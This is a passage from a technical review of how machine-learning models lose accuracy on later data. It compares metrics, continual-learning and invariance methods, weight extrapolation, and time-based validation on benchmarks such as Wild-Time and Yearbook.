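Some pairs of models switch rank at the 1944 cutoff. CLIP-B32, a frozen encoder, scored 94.3% on 1944 portraits, and the large multilayer perceptron scored 87.9%. On later portraits, CLIP-B32 averaged 69.9% and the perceptron 74.6%. Seven of the nine frozen encoders fall below the line for this cutoff. They separated the 1944 portraits nearly as well as networks trained from scratch, but their output layers lost more accuracy on later portraits. Such cases don't show up in the near-perfect fit over the whole matrix because it averages over a hundred cutoffs.

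The yearly test sets are small, and averaging over five runs doesn't help much because all the runs use the same portraits. The spacing of the published scores implies about 71 held-out portraits for 1978, half the 150 assumed earlier, and about 38 for 2012. A model that is right on 70% of all such portraits would typically score about five points above or below that on a sample of 71. Part of this error is common to all the models, because some samples are harder, and it shifts the whole fitted line sideways. The part that differs between models makes the line too flat. The true slopes for 1978 and 2012 are therefore probably higher than those in the table, while the estimate for 1944, with about 150 portraits, should be less affected.

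Fitting a line for 1905 isn't worthwhile because the models were scored on only two portraits, and their scores range from 40% to 70%. On arXiv, the two weak encoders, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, again widen the range of scores, so the lines for that dataset are a poor guide to how much a small difference between two good models will matter.

The cutoffs also differ in ways other than the time gap. A model with a 2012 cutoff was trained on far more portraits than one with a 1944 cutoff, and some years are harder than others. Of the 21 models with a 1978 cutoff, 18 did better on later years than on 1978, and the line predicts that a model with 70% accuracy on 1978 portraits will get about 75% on later years. A table with one row per cutoff can't separate the effect of the gap from these differences.

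### Why accuracy can rise with the gap

Yao and colleagues use a single cutoff per dataset for their year-by-year results, so the amount of training data stays fixed along each curve. On the satellite images and both hospital tasks, performance falls as the test period moves away from the cutoff. The hospital data have only two later periods, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019, and the published averages and minima imply a large fall between them, if the second period was the worse one in every run. With ordinary training on past data, the AUC for mortality was about 91% on held-out past admissions, 80% in the first later period and 66% in the second. For readmission, accuracy went from 73% to about 63% and then 59%.

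On HuffPost and arXiv, accuracy was highest in the first of the later years. On Yearbook, accuracy went both down and up, and it was higher in the early 1990s than in the early 1980s.

An identity shows how this can happen. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy on period τ of a model trained through period t. Then

A(t, τ) = A(τ, τ) − [A(τ, τ) − A(t, τ)].

The first term is the accuracy of an up-to-date model on that period, and the bracket is the accuracy lost by using an old one. Suppose an up-to-date model gets 86% on portraits from 1980 and 95% on portraits from 1995, and a 1970 model does 6 points worse on the 1980 portraits and 9 points worse on the 1995 ones. The 1970 model then gets 80% in 1980 and 86% in 1995, so its accuracy rises even though the gap between it and the up-to-date model grows.

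Drift can also reverse. In a dataset with seasonal changes, a model trained in January might do better the following January than in July, and an old hairstyle can come back into fashion. In such cases, the accuracy lost by using an old model rises and falls as the gap grows, so the number of months or years is a poor measure of how much the data has changed.

Other changes come all at once. In the drug-discovery dataset that Yao and colleagues left out of their benchmark, models predict how strongly a candidate drug binds to its target. Predictions from a model trained on 2013–2016 had an average correlation of 0.36 with the true values for 2017–2020, compared with 0.72 for a model trained on all years. The loss appeared in 2017, so for such data a one-year gap can reduce accuracy about as much as a four-year gap.

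All of this can happen while the models keep the same ranking. A hard year lowers every model's accuracy. In the Gaussian model, it also lowers the slope for that year, but the slope recovers when an easier year follows. The slope could therefore also rise and fall as the gap grows.

### Separating old models from hard years

*Tracking Adaptation Time* turns the comparison with an up-to-date model into a ratio, called the temporal transfer ratio:

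g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ), with values above 1 cut to 1.

A ratio of 1 means the old model does as well on period τ as a model trained for that period, however hard the period is. For a given cutoff, the *temporal adaptation score* is the old model's average accuracy over the next few periods divided by the average accuracy of up-to-date models on the same periods.

In the main example, a portrait classifier built on learned image features scored about 99% in-distribution around 1970 and about 77% on the years after. Its temporal adaptation score was about 90%, so up-to-date models must have averaged about 86% (77/0.9) on those later years. About 13 points of the 22-point drop came from the later years being harder, and about 9 from the model being out of date. This agrees with the low scores of Holzinger and Colletti's models on 1978 portraits, even with a 1978 cutoff.

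A ratio of 90% is less impressive in a task with two classes, because guessing already gets 50% accuracy. If up-to-date models reach 86%, guessing has a ratio of 58%. The up-to-date models beat guessing by 36 points and the old classifier beat it by 27, about 75% as much.

The ratio also depends on how good the up-to-date model is. *Tracking Adaptation Time* describes that model's accuracy as the maximum achievable for the period, but it may not be if the model learned from only a little recent data. On satellite images, the paper's ordinarily trained model scored 31.9% in-distribution, while the version in Wild-Time, trained once on all the past years together, scored 58.1%. A weak up-to-date model makes an old model look better adapted than it is. Capping the ratio at 1 hides the cases where the old model beats the new one, which would reveal this problem.

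A higher ratio also doesn't mean a more accurate model, because each method is compared with its own up-to-date version. On the satellite images, the method with the highest temporal adaptation score, 80.1%, averaged 26.8% on future images, while another method scored 75.9% but averaged 27.1%. As with decay, a model that is poor in every period can score well on the ratio.

The paper also proposes two measures in units of time. One, the *stability horizon*, is the longest gap at which the ratio is still above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, one method on the satellite images had an average stability horizon of 5.1 years. Because the definition takes the longest such gap, the horizon of a model that falls below the threshold and later recovers includes the years when it was below. This could matter on data like Yearbook, where accuracy rises and falls.

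The *drift horizon* is the first time gap at which a model's accumulated change in accuracy passes a threshold. For each year after the cutoff, the calculation takes the absolute difference from the model's accuracy at the cutoff, subtracts a small allowance for noise, and adds the result to a running total. A single lasting drop therefore counts again every year. Improvements count as well as losses, and the measure makes no correction for hard years. *Tracking Adaptation Time* reports a drift horizon of about six years for most methods and interprets this as a common limit beyond which adaptation fails. But the test covered only six years, and the paper recorded seven when the total never passed the threshold. For the one method with published yearly values, eight of the ten were sevens. The six-year figure therefore mostly reflects the length of the test.

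### Measuring the slope against the gap

None of the studies cited here reports how the slope of the line changes with the gap. The accuracy matrices that Holzinger and Colletti published for their individual training runs could be used to measure this. The accuracies of the 21 yearbook models give a scatter plot for every pair of cutoff and later year.

The best approach would be to follow one row of the matrix at a time. For a 1950 cutoff, there would be one plot for each test year from 1951 to 2013, with each model's accuracy on held-out portraits from 1950 on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the test year on the vertical axis. Each plot gives a slope and an R². Only the test year changes within a row, because the models, their training data and their in-distribution scores stay the same. Random error in those scores therefore flattens every line in the row by the same factor, which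 cancels when the slope at a gap of 20 years is divided by the slope at a gap of one year. Using held-out portraits from the last ten training years instead of one would also reduce the error.

Hard years need a similar correction. For each test year, a second line could relate the scores of up-to-date models in that year to the same designs' scores in 1950. If both lines flatten by the same amount, the designs simply differ less in the later year, whether or not the models are old. On the probit scale, the 21 models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.47 on 1944 portraits with a 1944 cutoff, but only 0.32 on 1978 portraits with a 1978 cutoff. Part of the low slope for 1944 may therefore have nothing to do with old training data.

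Repeating the measurement for every cutoff from about 1930 would avoid the years with only a handful of portraits, and comparing the results across cutoffs would show whether drift was faster in some decades than in others. Training-set size would still affect that comparison, because each later model is trained on all the portraits used for the earlier ones and more. To remove this effect, researchers would have to retrain the models on equal numbers of portraits at each cutoff. The original Yearbook runs, which covered 21 models, five seeds and every cutoff, took about 24 hours of training and 9 hours of testing on a single graphics processor.

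## Does continual learning, or any other training method, help on future data?

Most of the models used to fit the lines were trained with ERM, which ignores dates. A method that uses the dates, or looks for patterns that hold across periods, might do better on future data. It could raise accuracy in both periods, which only moves the model along the line, or it could raise future accuracy above what the line predicts, which is effective robustness. Yao and colleagues compared ERM with 12 other methods on Wild-Time, and several groups have since rerun parts of that comparison or proposed new methods.

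### Training on one period at a time

Continual-learning methods train a model on the periods in order. The simplest is *sequential fine-tuning*, which trains on the earliest period, then continues from the resulting weights on the next one, and so on. Each step uses the ordinary update

θ ← θ − η g,

where θ is the list of weights, η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss on a batch from the current period. The last periods have the most influence on the final weights, so the model may lose accuracy on the early ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Wild-Time includes three methods that try to prevent it.

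*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered in earlier periods. In its standard form, the loss for period t is

L(θ) = L_t(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

L_t is the ordinary loss on the new data, θ*_i is the value of weight i after the previous period, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i is the importance of weight i, measured by how strongly a small change in that weight affects the model's predicted probabilities on the old data. If one weight has an importance of 10 and another has 0.1, moving the first adds 100 times as much to the penalty as moving the second the same distance.

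*Synaptic intelligence* (SI) uses the same kind of penalty but computes each weight's importance during training. At every update, it records how much moving each weight reduced the loss, then divides the weight's total by the square of the distance it moved over the period.

*Averaged gradient episodic memory* (A-GEM) keeps a sample of old examples, 1,000 of them in Wild-Time. At each update it computes the gradient g on the new batch and the gradient m on a batch from the memory. If the two point in broadly the same direction (g·m ≥ 0), it uses g as it is. Otherwise the update would raise the loss on the old examples, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

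g′ = g − (g·m / m·m) m.

With g = (3, −1) and m = (0, 1), for example, g′ is (3, 0).

Researchers designed EWC, SI and A-GEM mainly to preserve accuracy on old data. Yao and colleagues give this as one reason the methods don't reliably help on data from after the training period.

### Looking for what stays the same

Invariance methods look for patterns that hold across several groups of data. A stream of dated examples has no ready-made groups, so Yao and colleagues formed them with a sliding window. If the data cover T periods and each window covers L of them, there are T − L + 1 overlapping groups. For example, ten years of data and a four-year window give seven groups. Yao and colleagues added the suffix -T to the names of the methods they adapted this way.

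- CORAL-T adds a penalty for differences between windows in the mean and covariance of the features that the network computes.
- GroupDRO-T minimizes the loss on the worst window instead of the average loss.
- IRM-T multiplies the model's outputs by a dummy number fixed at 1 and penalizes the squared derivative of each window's loss with respect to that number. The penalty is zero when no small rescaling of the outputs would lower the loss in any window.

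Two other methods create artificial training examples. *Mixup* blends two inputs, λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, and blends their labels in the same proportions. *LISA*, in the version used here, blends only examples with the same label, such as two portraits of girls that may come from different decades. Blending is meant to remove details specific to one period.

*Stochastic weight averaging* (SWA) averages the weights from several points in an ordinary training run. On the two image datasets, Yao and colleagues also tried SimCLR and SwAV, which train a network on altered copies of the same images before it learns from the labels.

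### The 2022 results

The table gives each method's average score on future data in Wild-Time's single-split test. Mortality is scored by AUC and the other tasks by accuracy.

| Method | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | Readmission | Mortality | HuffPost | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.5 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 50.3 |
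| EWC | 80.1 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 |
| SI | 78.7 | 44.3 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 70.5 | 50.2 |
| A-GEM | 81.0 | 44.1 | 64.0 | 61.8 | 70.2 | 50.3 |
| CORAL-T | 77.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 42.3 |
| GroupDRO-T | 77.1 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 76.9 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| IRM-T | 80.5 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 35.8 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 45.1 |
| LISA | 83.7 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 47.8 |
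| SWA | 84.3 | 54.1 | 59.9 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 44.4 |

No method beats ERM on every task, and Yao and colleagues conclude that none is consistently more robust. The four continual-learning methods score more than 4 points above ERM on arXiv but about 10 below it on FMoW-Time. Their scores are within 0.3 points of one another on each task, so training on the years in order, which all four do, matters much more there than how they prevent forgetting.

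The differences on arXiv and FMoW-Time are many times larger than the variation between runs, and they persist with other networks. On arXiv, fine-tuning also beat ERM by 3.5 points with BERT and 4.5 with ALBERT, two other pretrained text models. On FMoW-Time, it lost to ERM by about 7 points with two other image networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50. Most of the other differences are less certain. ERM's scores have a standard deviation between runs of 9 points on mortality and 6 on Yearbook, and the variation on Yearbook could account for the apparent gains of LISA and SWA there.

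Yao and colleagues write that incremental training does worse than invariant learning on every task except Yearbook, but their table contradicts this on two tasks. On arXiv, all four continual-learning methods (50.2% to 50.4%) beat all five methods they class as invariant learning (35.8% to 47.8%). On readmission, the continual-learning methods score 62.2% to 66.4% and the invariant-learning methods score 56.1% to 58.8%. The claim holds for mortality, where every invariant-learning method is at least 10 points ahead, and for FMoW-Time on average. On HuffPost, the two groups differ by 0.3 points.

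However, the readmission gains may mean little, because higher accuracy on this task could reflect a tendency to predict the more common outcome. When Yao and colleagues cut the training data to a third, mixup and LISA both scored 30.29% in the worse of the two future periods, with no variation between runs. A model that gave every patient the same answer would produce such a result. If the models did this, giving every patient the opposite answer would score about 70% in that period, more than any method's average with the full data.

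Yao and colleagues also report that ERM stays ahead with the smaller training set, but their results again don't show this. The continual-learning methods beat ERM by 9 to 15 points on readmission and by more than 2 points on arXiv. On HuffPost, which has 11 categories, every method scored between 11% and 16%, so those runs evidently failed to train.

### Above the line or along it?

The satellite images allow a direct check because Baek and colleagues measured a probit slope of 0.952 for the line that ordinary neural networks follow. Their test years differ from Wild-Time's, so the calculation below keeps their slope and shifts the line vertically to pass through ERM's result.

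| Method on FMoW-Time | In-distribution accuracy | Future accuracy | Predicted by the line | Distance in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0 (by construction) |
| SWA | 58.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.0 |
| Mixup | 56.9% | 53.7% | 53.0% | +0.7 |
| LISA | 55.1% | 52.3% | 51.2% | +1.1 |
| CORAL-T | 52.6% | 49.4% | 48.8% | +0.6 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 47.7% | 44.2% | 44.1% | +0.1 |
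| IRM-T | 46.6% | 45.0% | 43.1% | +1.9 |

All 13 methods lie within 2 points of the line relating in-distribution accuracy to future accuracy. Sequential fine-tuning loses 10 points of in-distribution accuracy, and its future accuracy drops by almost exactly the amount the line predicts. On these images, changing the training method has much the same effect as changing the network, and none of the alternatives is more accurate than ERM in either period.

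On arXiv, the continual-learning methods do deviate from the line. Fine-tuning has lower in-distribution accuracy than ERM (51.4% versus 53.8%) but higher future accuracy (50.3% versus 45.9%). Any upward-sloping line through ERM's point predicts less than 45.9% future accuracy for a model with 51.4% in-distribution accuracy, so fine-tuning has an effective robustness of more than 4 points. CORAL-T falls below the line, trailing ERM by only half a point in-distribution but by 3.6 points on future papers.

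Part of this effective robustness arises because Wild-Time averages in-distribution accuracy over all the training years, so a method that favours recent years gets a lower average because it does worse on older ones.

| Method | Early period | Middle period | Last training period | Average | Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% | 46% |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 44% | 50% | 59% | 51% | 50% |

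Pooled training loses 8 points on future data relative to its average accuracy over the training periods, while fine-tuning loses only 1. Relative to accuracy in the last training period, fine-tuning loses 9 points, more than pooled training does. Fine-tuning looks robust mostly because it has poor accuracy on old data. Its 4-point lead on future data is the same with either baseline, so methods are better compared on future accuracy. Yao and colleagues publish only the averages, so it is impossible to separate the two effects in their data.

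In-distribution accuracy is still a fair guide to choosing among the 13 methods, except on arXiv and mortality. On Yearbook, FMoW-Time, readmission and HuffPost, the method with the highest in-distribution score is also the best on future data, or within 0.2 points of the best. On arXiv, ERM has the highest in-distribution score but does 4.5 points worse than the best method on future data. On mortality, ERM also has the highest in-distribution score, but CORAL-T, which has nearly the lowest, does 5 points better on later admissions. The mortality results are very noisy, though.

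### Estimating the weights of a future model

If a model's weights change steadily as it trains on one year after another, the next year's weights might be predictable. Madaan and colleagues tested this idea by comparing four ways to produce weights for a later period without any data from it. At time t, each method could use only the current data and the saved weights θ₁, …, θ_t from training on each period in turn.

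The simplest uses the *most recent model*, θ_t, unchanged. *Averaging* combines all the saved models:

θ̃ = Σ_i α_i θ_i, with every α_i at least 0 and the α_i adding up to 1.

*Downscaling* multiplies the latest weights by a number α between 0 and 1. The reason for trying it is that weights tend to grow as fine-tuning continues, and large weights can make a model overconfident on data unlike its training data. *Taylor extrapolation* continues the latest change:

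θ̃ = θ_t + α (θ_t − θ_{t−Δ}) / Δ,

where Δ is the time between the two saved models. If a weight went from 1.0 to 1.2 in the past year, extrapolating by a full year gives 1.4, while averaging gives 1.1.

Madaan and colleagues ran these methods on news text from 2012 to 2016, divided by month, with two sizes of the language model T5. They also compared them with ERM and several of the older methods on four Wild-Time datasets, using a streaming test like Wild-Time's Eval-Stream. The table gives average accuracy over the few periods after each update.

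| Method | Yearbook | HuffPost | arXiv | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Downscaling | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| ERM on all data so far | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
| EWC | 92.8 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 18.0 |
| CORAL | 88.6 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 31.8 |
| GroupDRO | 86.4 | 67.6 | 40.6 | 30.8 |
| IRM | 90.2 | 68.3 | 39.4 | 30.5 |
| Average of past models | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
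| Taylor extrapolation | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |

The paper's main finding is that no method consistently beats the most recent model. According to the caption of the published table, the most recent model does better than the baselines on all four datasets, but EWC is 0.2 points ahead on Yearbook and ERM is 0.5 points ahead on FMoW. Neither lead is certain, because the first is smaller than the variation between runs and the second is about as large. The published table also has some errors. Its A-GEM row, left out above, repeats the IRM figures for Yearbook and arXiv, including the standard deviations. For Taylor extrapolation on FMoW, it lists a worst-case accuracy of 14.7%, which is impossible because it is higher than the average of 12.5%.

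These numbers also help interpret the Eval-Stream results that Wild-Time presents as graphs. Yao and colleagues write that invariance methods do slightly better than continual learning on most tasks, although their main text lists FMoW-Time, HuffPost and arXiv as exceptions. In the newer test, all three invariance methods score below both ERM and the most recent model on all four datasets, including Yearbook.

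On Wild-Time, downscaling scored the same as the recent model because the best α was always 1, which leaves the model unchanged. On news text it helped a little. For yearly summarization models tested two years ahead, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) averaged 7.56 with downscaling, 7.58 for the recent model and 9.27 with Taylor extrapolation. Downscaling's advantage over the recent model was larger in the second year (7.59 against 7.66).

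### Why extrapolation failed

The difference between two saved models' weights shows how to update the model for future data only if it reflects a change in the data. It may not, because many settings of a neural network's weights compute the same function. For example, a tiny network might have two hidden units, with incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weights 3 and 1. Each unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by its outgoing weight. The network adds the two results, so for a positive input x it outputs 3×1x + 1×2x = 5x.

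Suppose the network is retrained a year later on data that has not changed, and the two units end up in the opposite order, with incoming weights 2 and 1 and outgoing weights 1 and 3. The output is still 5x. Extrapolating the change in weights by one more year gives incoming weights 3 and 0 and outgoing weights −1 and 5, and the output becomes −3x. Averaging the two networks' weights gives 6x, which is also wrong but closer to 5x.

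Madaan and colleagues tested extrapolating model weights on simulated data whose true relationship changed smoothly over time. For a linear model, which has only one best set of weights, extrapolation predicted the future weights almost perfectly. It did not work for a small neural network, although the network had fitted each period's data just as well.

Sequential fine-tuning reduces this problem because each model starts from the previous one, so its units are unlikely to change places. On news text, it moved the weights along a smooth path, and every method did better with it than with models trained separately for each month from the same pretrained model. Madaan and colleagues conclude that sequential fine-tuning is necessary for extrapolation but not sufficient. Sequential fine-tuning also makes the weights grow over time, which downscaling partly undoes.

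A further test shows that a smooth path isn't enough. Madaan and colleagues chose α using validation data from the future months. The best value changed from month to month, was often below 1 and was sometimes negative, meaning that the best move was back towards the older model. They also tried to learn one typical monthly change from the whole series of saved models, but the result was still worse than the most recent model.

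### Tuning on future data

Every method here has settings such as λ or α, and the choice of data for tuning them can decide whether the method appears to work. Suppose 30 values of a setting are equally good, but chance makes their measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the best of the 30 will look about 2 points better than average. A researcher who picks that value using future data and reports its accuracy on the same data will report a gain of about 2 points that doesn't exist. Real differences between the values make the problem worse, because the researcher then picks the value that suits this particular future.

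Madaan and colleagues tuned α using only past and current data. They applied each candidate α to older saved models to produce weights for the current period, scored the results on current validation data, and used the best α for the next step. They argue that earlier successes relied on future data. Their main example is *time vectors*, a method from Nylund, Gururangan and Smith that extrapolates language models. It uses unlabelled text from the future period and tunes its settings on labelled future examples.

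Using labelled future data is a more serious problem than using unlabelled future data. By the time someone uses a model in 2027, unlabelled text from 2027 exists, so updating the model with it is a legitimate task, though a different one from forecasting. If the user had labelled examples from 2027, they could simply retrain the model, so a gain that depends on those labels is not evidence of what was achievable beforehand.

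The paper's description of downscaling is not entirely clear about whether α is chosen afresh at each step. Its appendix gives a single value for the small T5 model, 0.956892, for all months and both news tasks, found by a search between 0.9 and 1. That is hard to reconcile with a new choice at each step. The ambiguity matters little for the main conclusion, since downscaling was the only new method that helped and its gains were small.

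### Methods that report gains

Supporters of *temporal domain generalization*, which trains a model on a sequence of past periods for use on a later, unseen one, reply that earlier methods failed because they could not be applied to large models. In *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such methods struggle to beat ERM on larger benchmarks. Their method, TEA, trains one model on all past data, then fine-tunes it on each period in turn, from the latest to the earliest, to produce one "expert" per period. An SI penalty during fine-tuning keeps the experts' weights close together.

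TEA next finds the few directions in which the experts' weights differ most and forecasts the future model's position along each of them with a standard time-series method. If d_i is the distance of expert i from the forecast and d_max is the largest such distance, expert i gets the weight

α_i = (d_max − d_i)^r / Σ_j (d_max − d_j)^r,

where r controls how strongly the weights favour the nearest experts. The final model is the weighted average of the experts. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so TEA interpolates between past models and uses the forecast only to decide which ones count most. Its results therefore don't contradict the failure of extrapolation.

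| Training method | Yearbook | FMoW | HuffPost | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.46 | 59.76 | 71.50 | 52.38 |
| ERM, then fine-tuning on the last period | 95.42 | 60.49 | 71.33 | 54.57 |
| TEA | 95.95 | 62.45 | 72.12 | 55.23 |

The middle row shows the last period's expert used alone. This expert accounts for 93% of TEA's gain over ERM on Yearbook and 77% on arXiv, but only 27% on FMoW and none on HuffPost. The full method scores 0.5 to 2 points higher than the expert alone. When Liu, Miller and colleagues shuffled the order of the periods, TEA's score fell by 0.5 points on Yearbook and 1.6 on FMoW, so knowing the order contributes little more than that. The abstract claims an improvement of up to 69%, but this is a relative gain over an earlier method that scored about 40% on a photo dataset where ERM scored 64%.

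*Seq-to-Final* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2024) compared 16 methods on sequences of altered photographs and on the yearbook portraits, divided into eight decades. Pooling the earlier data and then fine-tuning on the final period tended to work well, and methods that used the order of the earlier periods did no better. However, the models had labelled examples from the final period, so the study tests how well methods adapt to current data rather than how well they predict on future data.

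The newest claim of a gain comes from Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*. Their method, LoTiC, leaves a pretrained model's weights fixed and adds a small update that depends on time:

ΔW(t) = B F_t A, with F_t = exp(tW).

B and A are thin matrices shared by all periods, and F_t is a small square matrix that changes smoothly with t, at a rate set by a learned matrix W. Putting a future date into the formula gives the model for that date. Unlike TEA, this method extrapolates, but only a few thousand numbers control how. It assumes that the best weights follow a simple path over time, which is the kind of explicit assumption Madaan and colleagues say forecasting needs.

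LoTiC came first in 14 of 15 comparisons. Its advantage was largest on two artificial tasks in which the data rotate by 18 degrees per period, a steady motion that suits its formula. On one of these tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 periods had a 0.9% error rate on later periods with LoTiC, against 21.8% with ERM. On real data the advantage was smaller and less consistent. With the smaller of two image models, error on future portraits was 9.3% for LoTiC and 13.8% for ERM. On HuffPost, the gain over ERM ranged from 0.3 to 2.8 points. The one loss was on arXiv with the largest model, where ordinary sequential fine-tuning had a 41.8% error rate and LoTiC 42.6%.

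The gain on portraits also depends on the form of F_t. Two other versions that Cai, Song and colleagues tried had error rates of 11.5% and 12.9%, compared with 11.7% for sequential fine-tuning. A user would have to choose the right version using only past data. TEA's advantage also did not carry over to this study, where TEA did worse than ERM on the portraits with both image models. Another weakness is that the larger language models date from 2024 and 2025, after the last headline and the last paper title in the test data, so their pretraining may have included test examples.

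### Fine-tuning against pooled training in four studies

All the recent comparisons include both sequential fine-tuning and pooled training (ERM), so the difference between them is the best-replicated result on training methods. The table gives the future accuracy of sequential fine-tuning minus that of ERM, in percentage points. For the last study, it uses the smallest model on each dataset.

| Study | Yearbook | FMoW | HuffPost | arXiv |
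|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | +2.5 | −9.8 | −0.8 | +4.4 |
| Madaan and colleagues | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.2 | +4.5 |
| Liu, Miller and colleagues | +6.3 | −5.8 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Cai, Song and colleagues | +2.1 | not tested | +0.1 | −2.8 |

Fine-tuning does better on the portraits every time and worse on the satellite images every time, though the margins vary widely. Both results make sense in terms of drift. Fashions from the 1930s are little help with portraits from the 1990s, so giving recent years more influence loses little useful information. The labels of satellite images barely change, so a method that forgets old images loses useful training data. On headlines, the difference is about a point or less in either direction.

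Wild-Time's clearest gain for continual learning, on arXiv, does not hold up as well. Training length may explain some of the disagreement. In Wild-Time, ERM training ran for 6,000 updates of 64 titles each, which covers about 38% of the training titles, most of them from the older years. Fine-tuning ends with updates on the latest year alone. When Liu, Miller and colleagues trained ERM for almost eight hours on one graphics processor, far longer than 384,000 short titles should take, it reached 52.4% accuracy and fine-tuning's advantage disappeared. The studies also use different cutoffs and test years, so this explanation is not certain. To test it, researchers could give both methods the same split and increase the number of updates until neither improves.

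## How can one choose a model, or estimate its future accuracy, from past data?

Someone choosing a model for next year has no data from next year, so they can only treat part of the past as if it were the future. The model that performs best can depend on how they do this.

### Random and time-based splits

A random split is right for some tasks, even when the data have dates. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, gives the example of two people with the same record of transactions. One wants to find past frauds to investigate, so a random split is appropriate because her test cases come from the same pool as her training cases. The other wants to stop new frauds as they happen, so he needs test cases later than all his training cases.

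An invented example shows how a random split and a split by time can favour different models. Suppose the price of a flat depends on its features plus a market level that changes every week, independently and with a variance of 1. Model M copies the level from training sales with a similar value in a column such as that week's mortgage rate. Model A always uses the average level. Under a random split, the training data include sales from the same week as each test sale, so the market level adds nothing to M's squared error and an average of 1 to A's. For a future week, M can only copy the level of a different week. The difference between two independent levels has a variance of 2, so the market level adds an average of 2 to M's squared error and still 1 to A's. The random split therefore favours M, although A predicts future prices more accurately.

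In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in eight industrial datasets, with tasks such as predicting loan defaults, delivery times and temperatures. They compared four models on three time-based splits of each dataset and three shuffled splits of the same sizes. In six of the eight datasets, XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, had a smaller lead over the neural networks on the time-based splits than on the shuffled ones. They suggest that tree models may benefit from information that leaks between dates in a random split. TabR, which looks up similar training rows for each prediction, as model M does, beat a plain neural network on two datasets, apparently on the shuffled splits, but was slightly behind on both on the benchmark's main time-based split.

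A model's lead can shrink without reversing, however. Among 18 methods on the main time-based split, XGBoost had an average rank of 2.9, compared with 3.8 for the best single neural network. Only an ensemble of those networks ranked better, at 2.4.

*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* compares ways of dividing past data between training and validation, the held-out data used to tune a model and decide when to stop training. The test data still come from a later period. Rubachev and colleagues had trained on the oldest data and validated on the newest. Choosing the validation data at random instead improved the test scores of 11 models by 2.17% on average, mainly because training then included the newest past data. In a separate test on three models, closing the time gap between training and test data improved scores by 1.62%.

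Random validation also raised the standard deviation of the scores by 154% on average. The paper proposes training on the newest data and validating on the oldest, with a time gap similar to the one before the test data. This gained 2.18% and raised the standard deviation by only 17%. The choice between the two validation methods also changed the ranking on the same future test data.

| Model | Average rank, random validation | Average rank, validation on the oldest data |
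|---|---|---|
| TabM (an efficient ensemble of neural networks) | 2.75 | 4.00 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 3.13 | 3.38 |
| CatBoost (trees) | 3.13 | 2.13 |
| ModernNCA (looks up similar rows) | 4.75 | 4.88 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 4.88 | 4.38 |
| FT-Transformer | 5.63 | 7.50 |

TabM is best with random validation, and CatBoost is best with the alternative. A later study, *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), uses the same set-up and also finds that ensemble-based models do well without a way to adapt to time.

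The test data should always be later than all the other data, but the newest of the earlier data are often more useful for training than for tuning. A score on randomly chosen validation data can help tune a model, but it is likely to be higher than the model's future accuracy.

### Rolling-origin validation

A single time-based split tests a model on only one stretch of later data, which may be unusually easy or hard. *Rolling-origin validation* repeats the test at several past cutoffs, much as Wild-Time's Eval-Stream does. For each cutoff t, the user trains a model on data through t and tests it on periods t+1 to t+k. *Beyond IID* builds its time-based test sets this way and leaves out any cutoff with less than half of the data before it, because a model trained on so little data would not represent the one in use.

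The invented accuracy matrix below is for a model G at the end of 2025, with k = 2.

| Trained through | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90% | 86% | 81% | not used |
| 2023 | | 91% | 86% | 83% |
| 2024 | | | 92% | 89% |
| 2025 | | | | 92% |

1. Train through 2022 and test on 2023 and 2024, which gives 86% and 81%.
2. Train through 2023 and test on 2024 and 2025, which gives 86% and 83%.
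3. Train through 2024 and test on 2025, which gives 89%. The data for 2026 do not exist yet.

The average accuracy is 87% one year after the cutoff and 82% two years after. The user computes these averages for every candidate model and compares the models at the time gap that matters. A user who retrains every year should choose the model with the best one-year average, even if another model has a better two-year average or higher accuracy on the diagonal.

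### Projecting one year ahead

The same matrix can be used to estimate a decay rate. One year after the cutoff, G had lost 4, 5 and 3 points compared with the diagonal, an average of 4. Its held-out accuracy in 2025 is 92%, so the projection for 2026 is 88%. After two years it had lost 9 and 8 points, an average of 8.5, so the projection for 2027 is 83.5%.

This requires retraining G at every past cutoff, which may be too expensive for a large model. A line fitted to cheaper models can replace the retraining. At each past cutoff, let x be a model's held-out accuracy and y its accuracy a year later, both on the probit scale. The least-squares line has

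slope = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (x − x̄)², and intercept = ȳ − slope × x̄,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the models. The table adds two more invented models, H and J.

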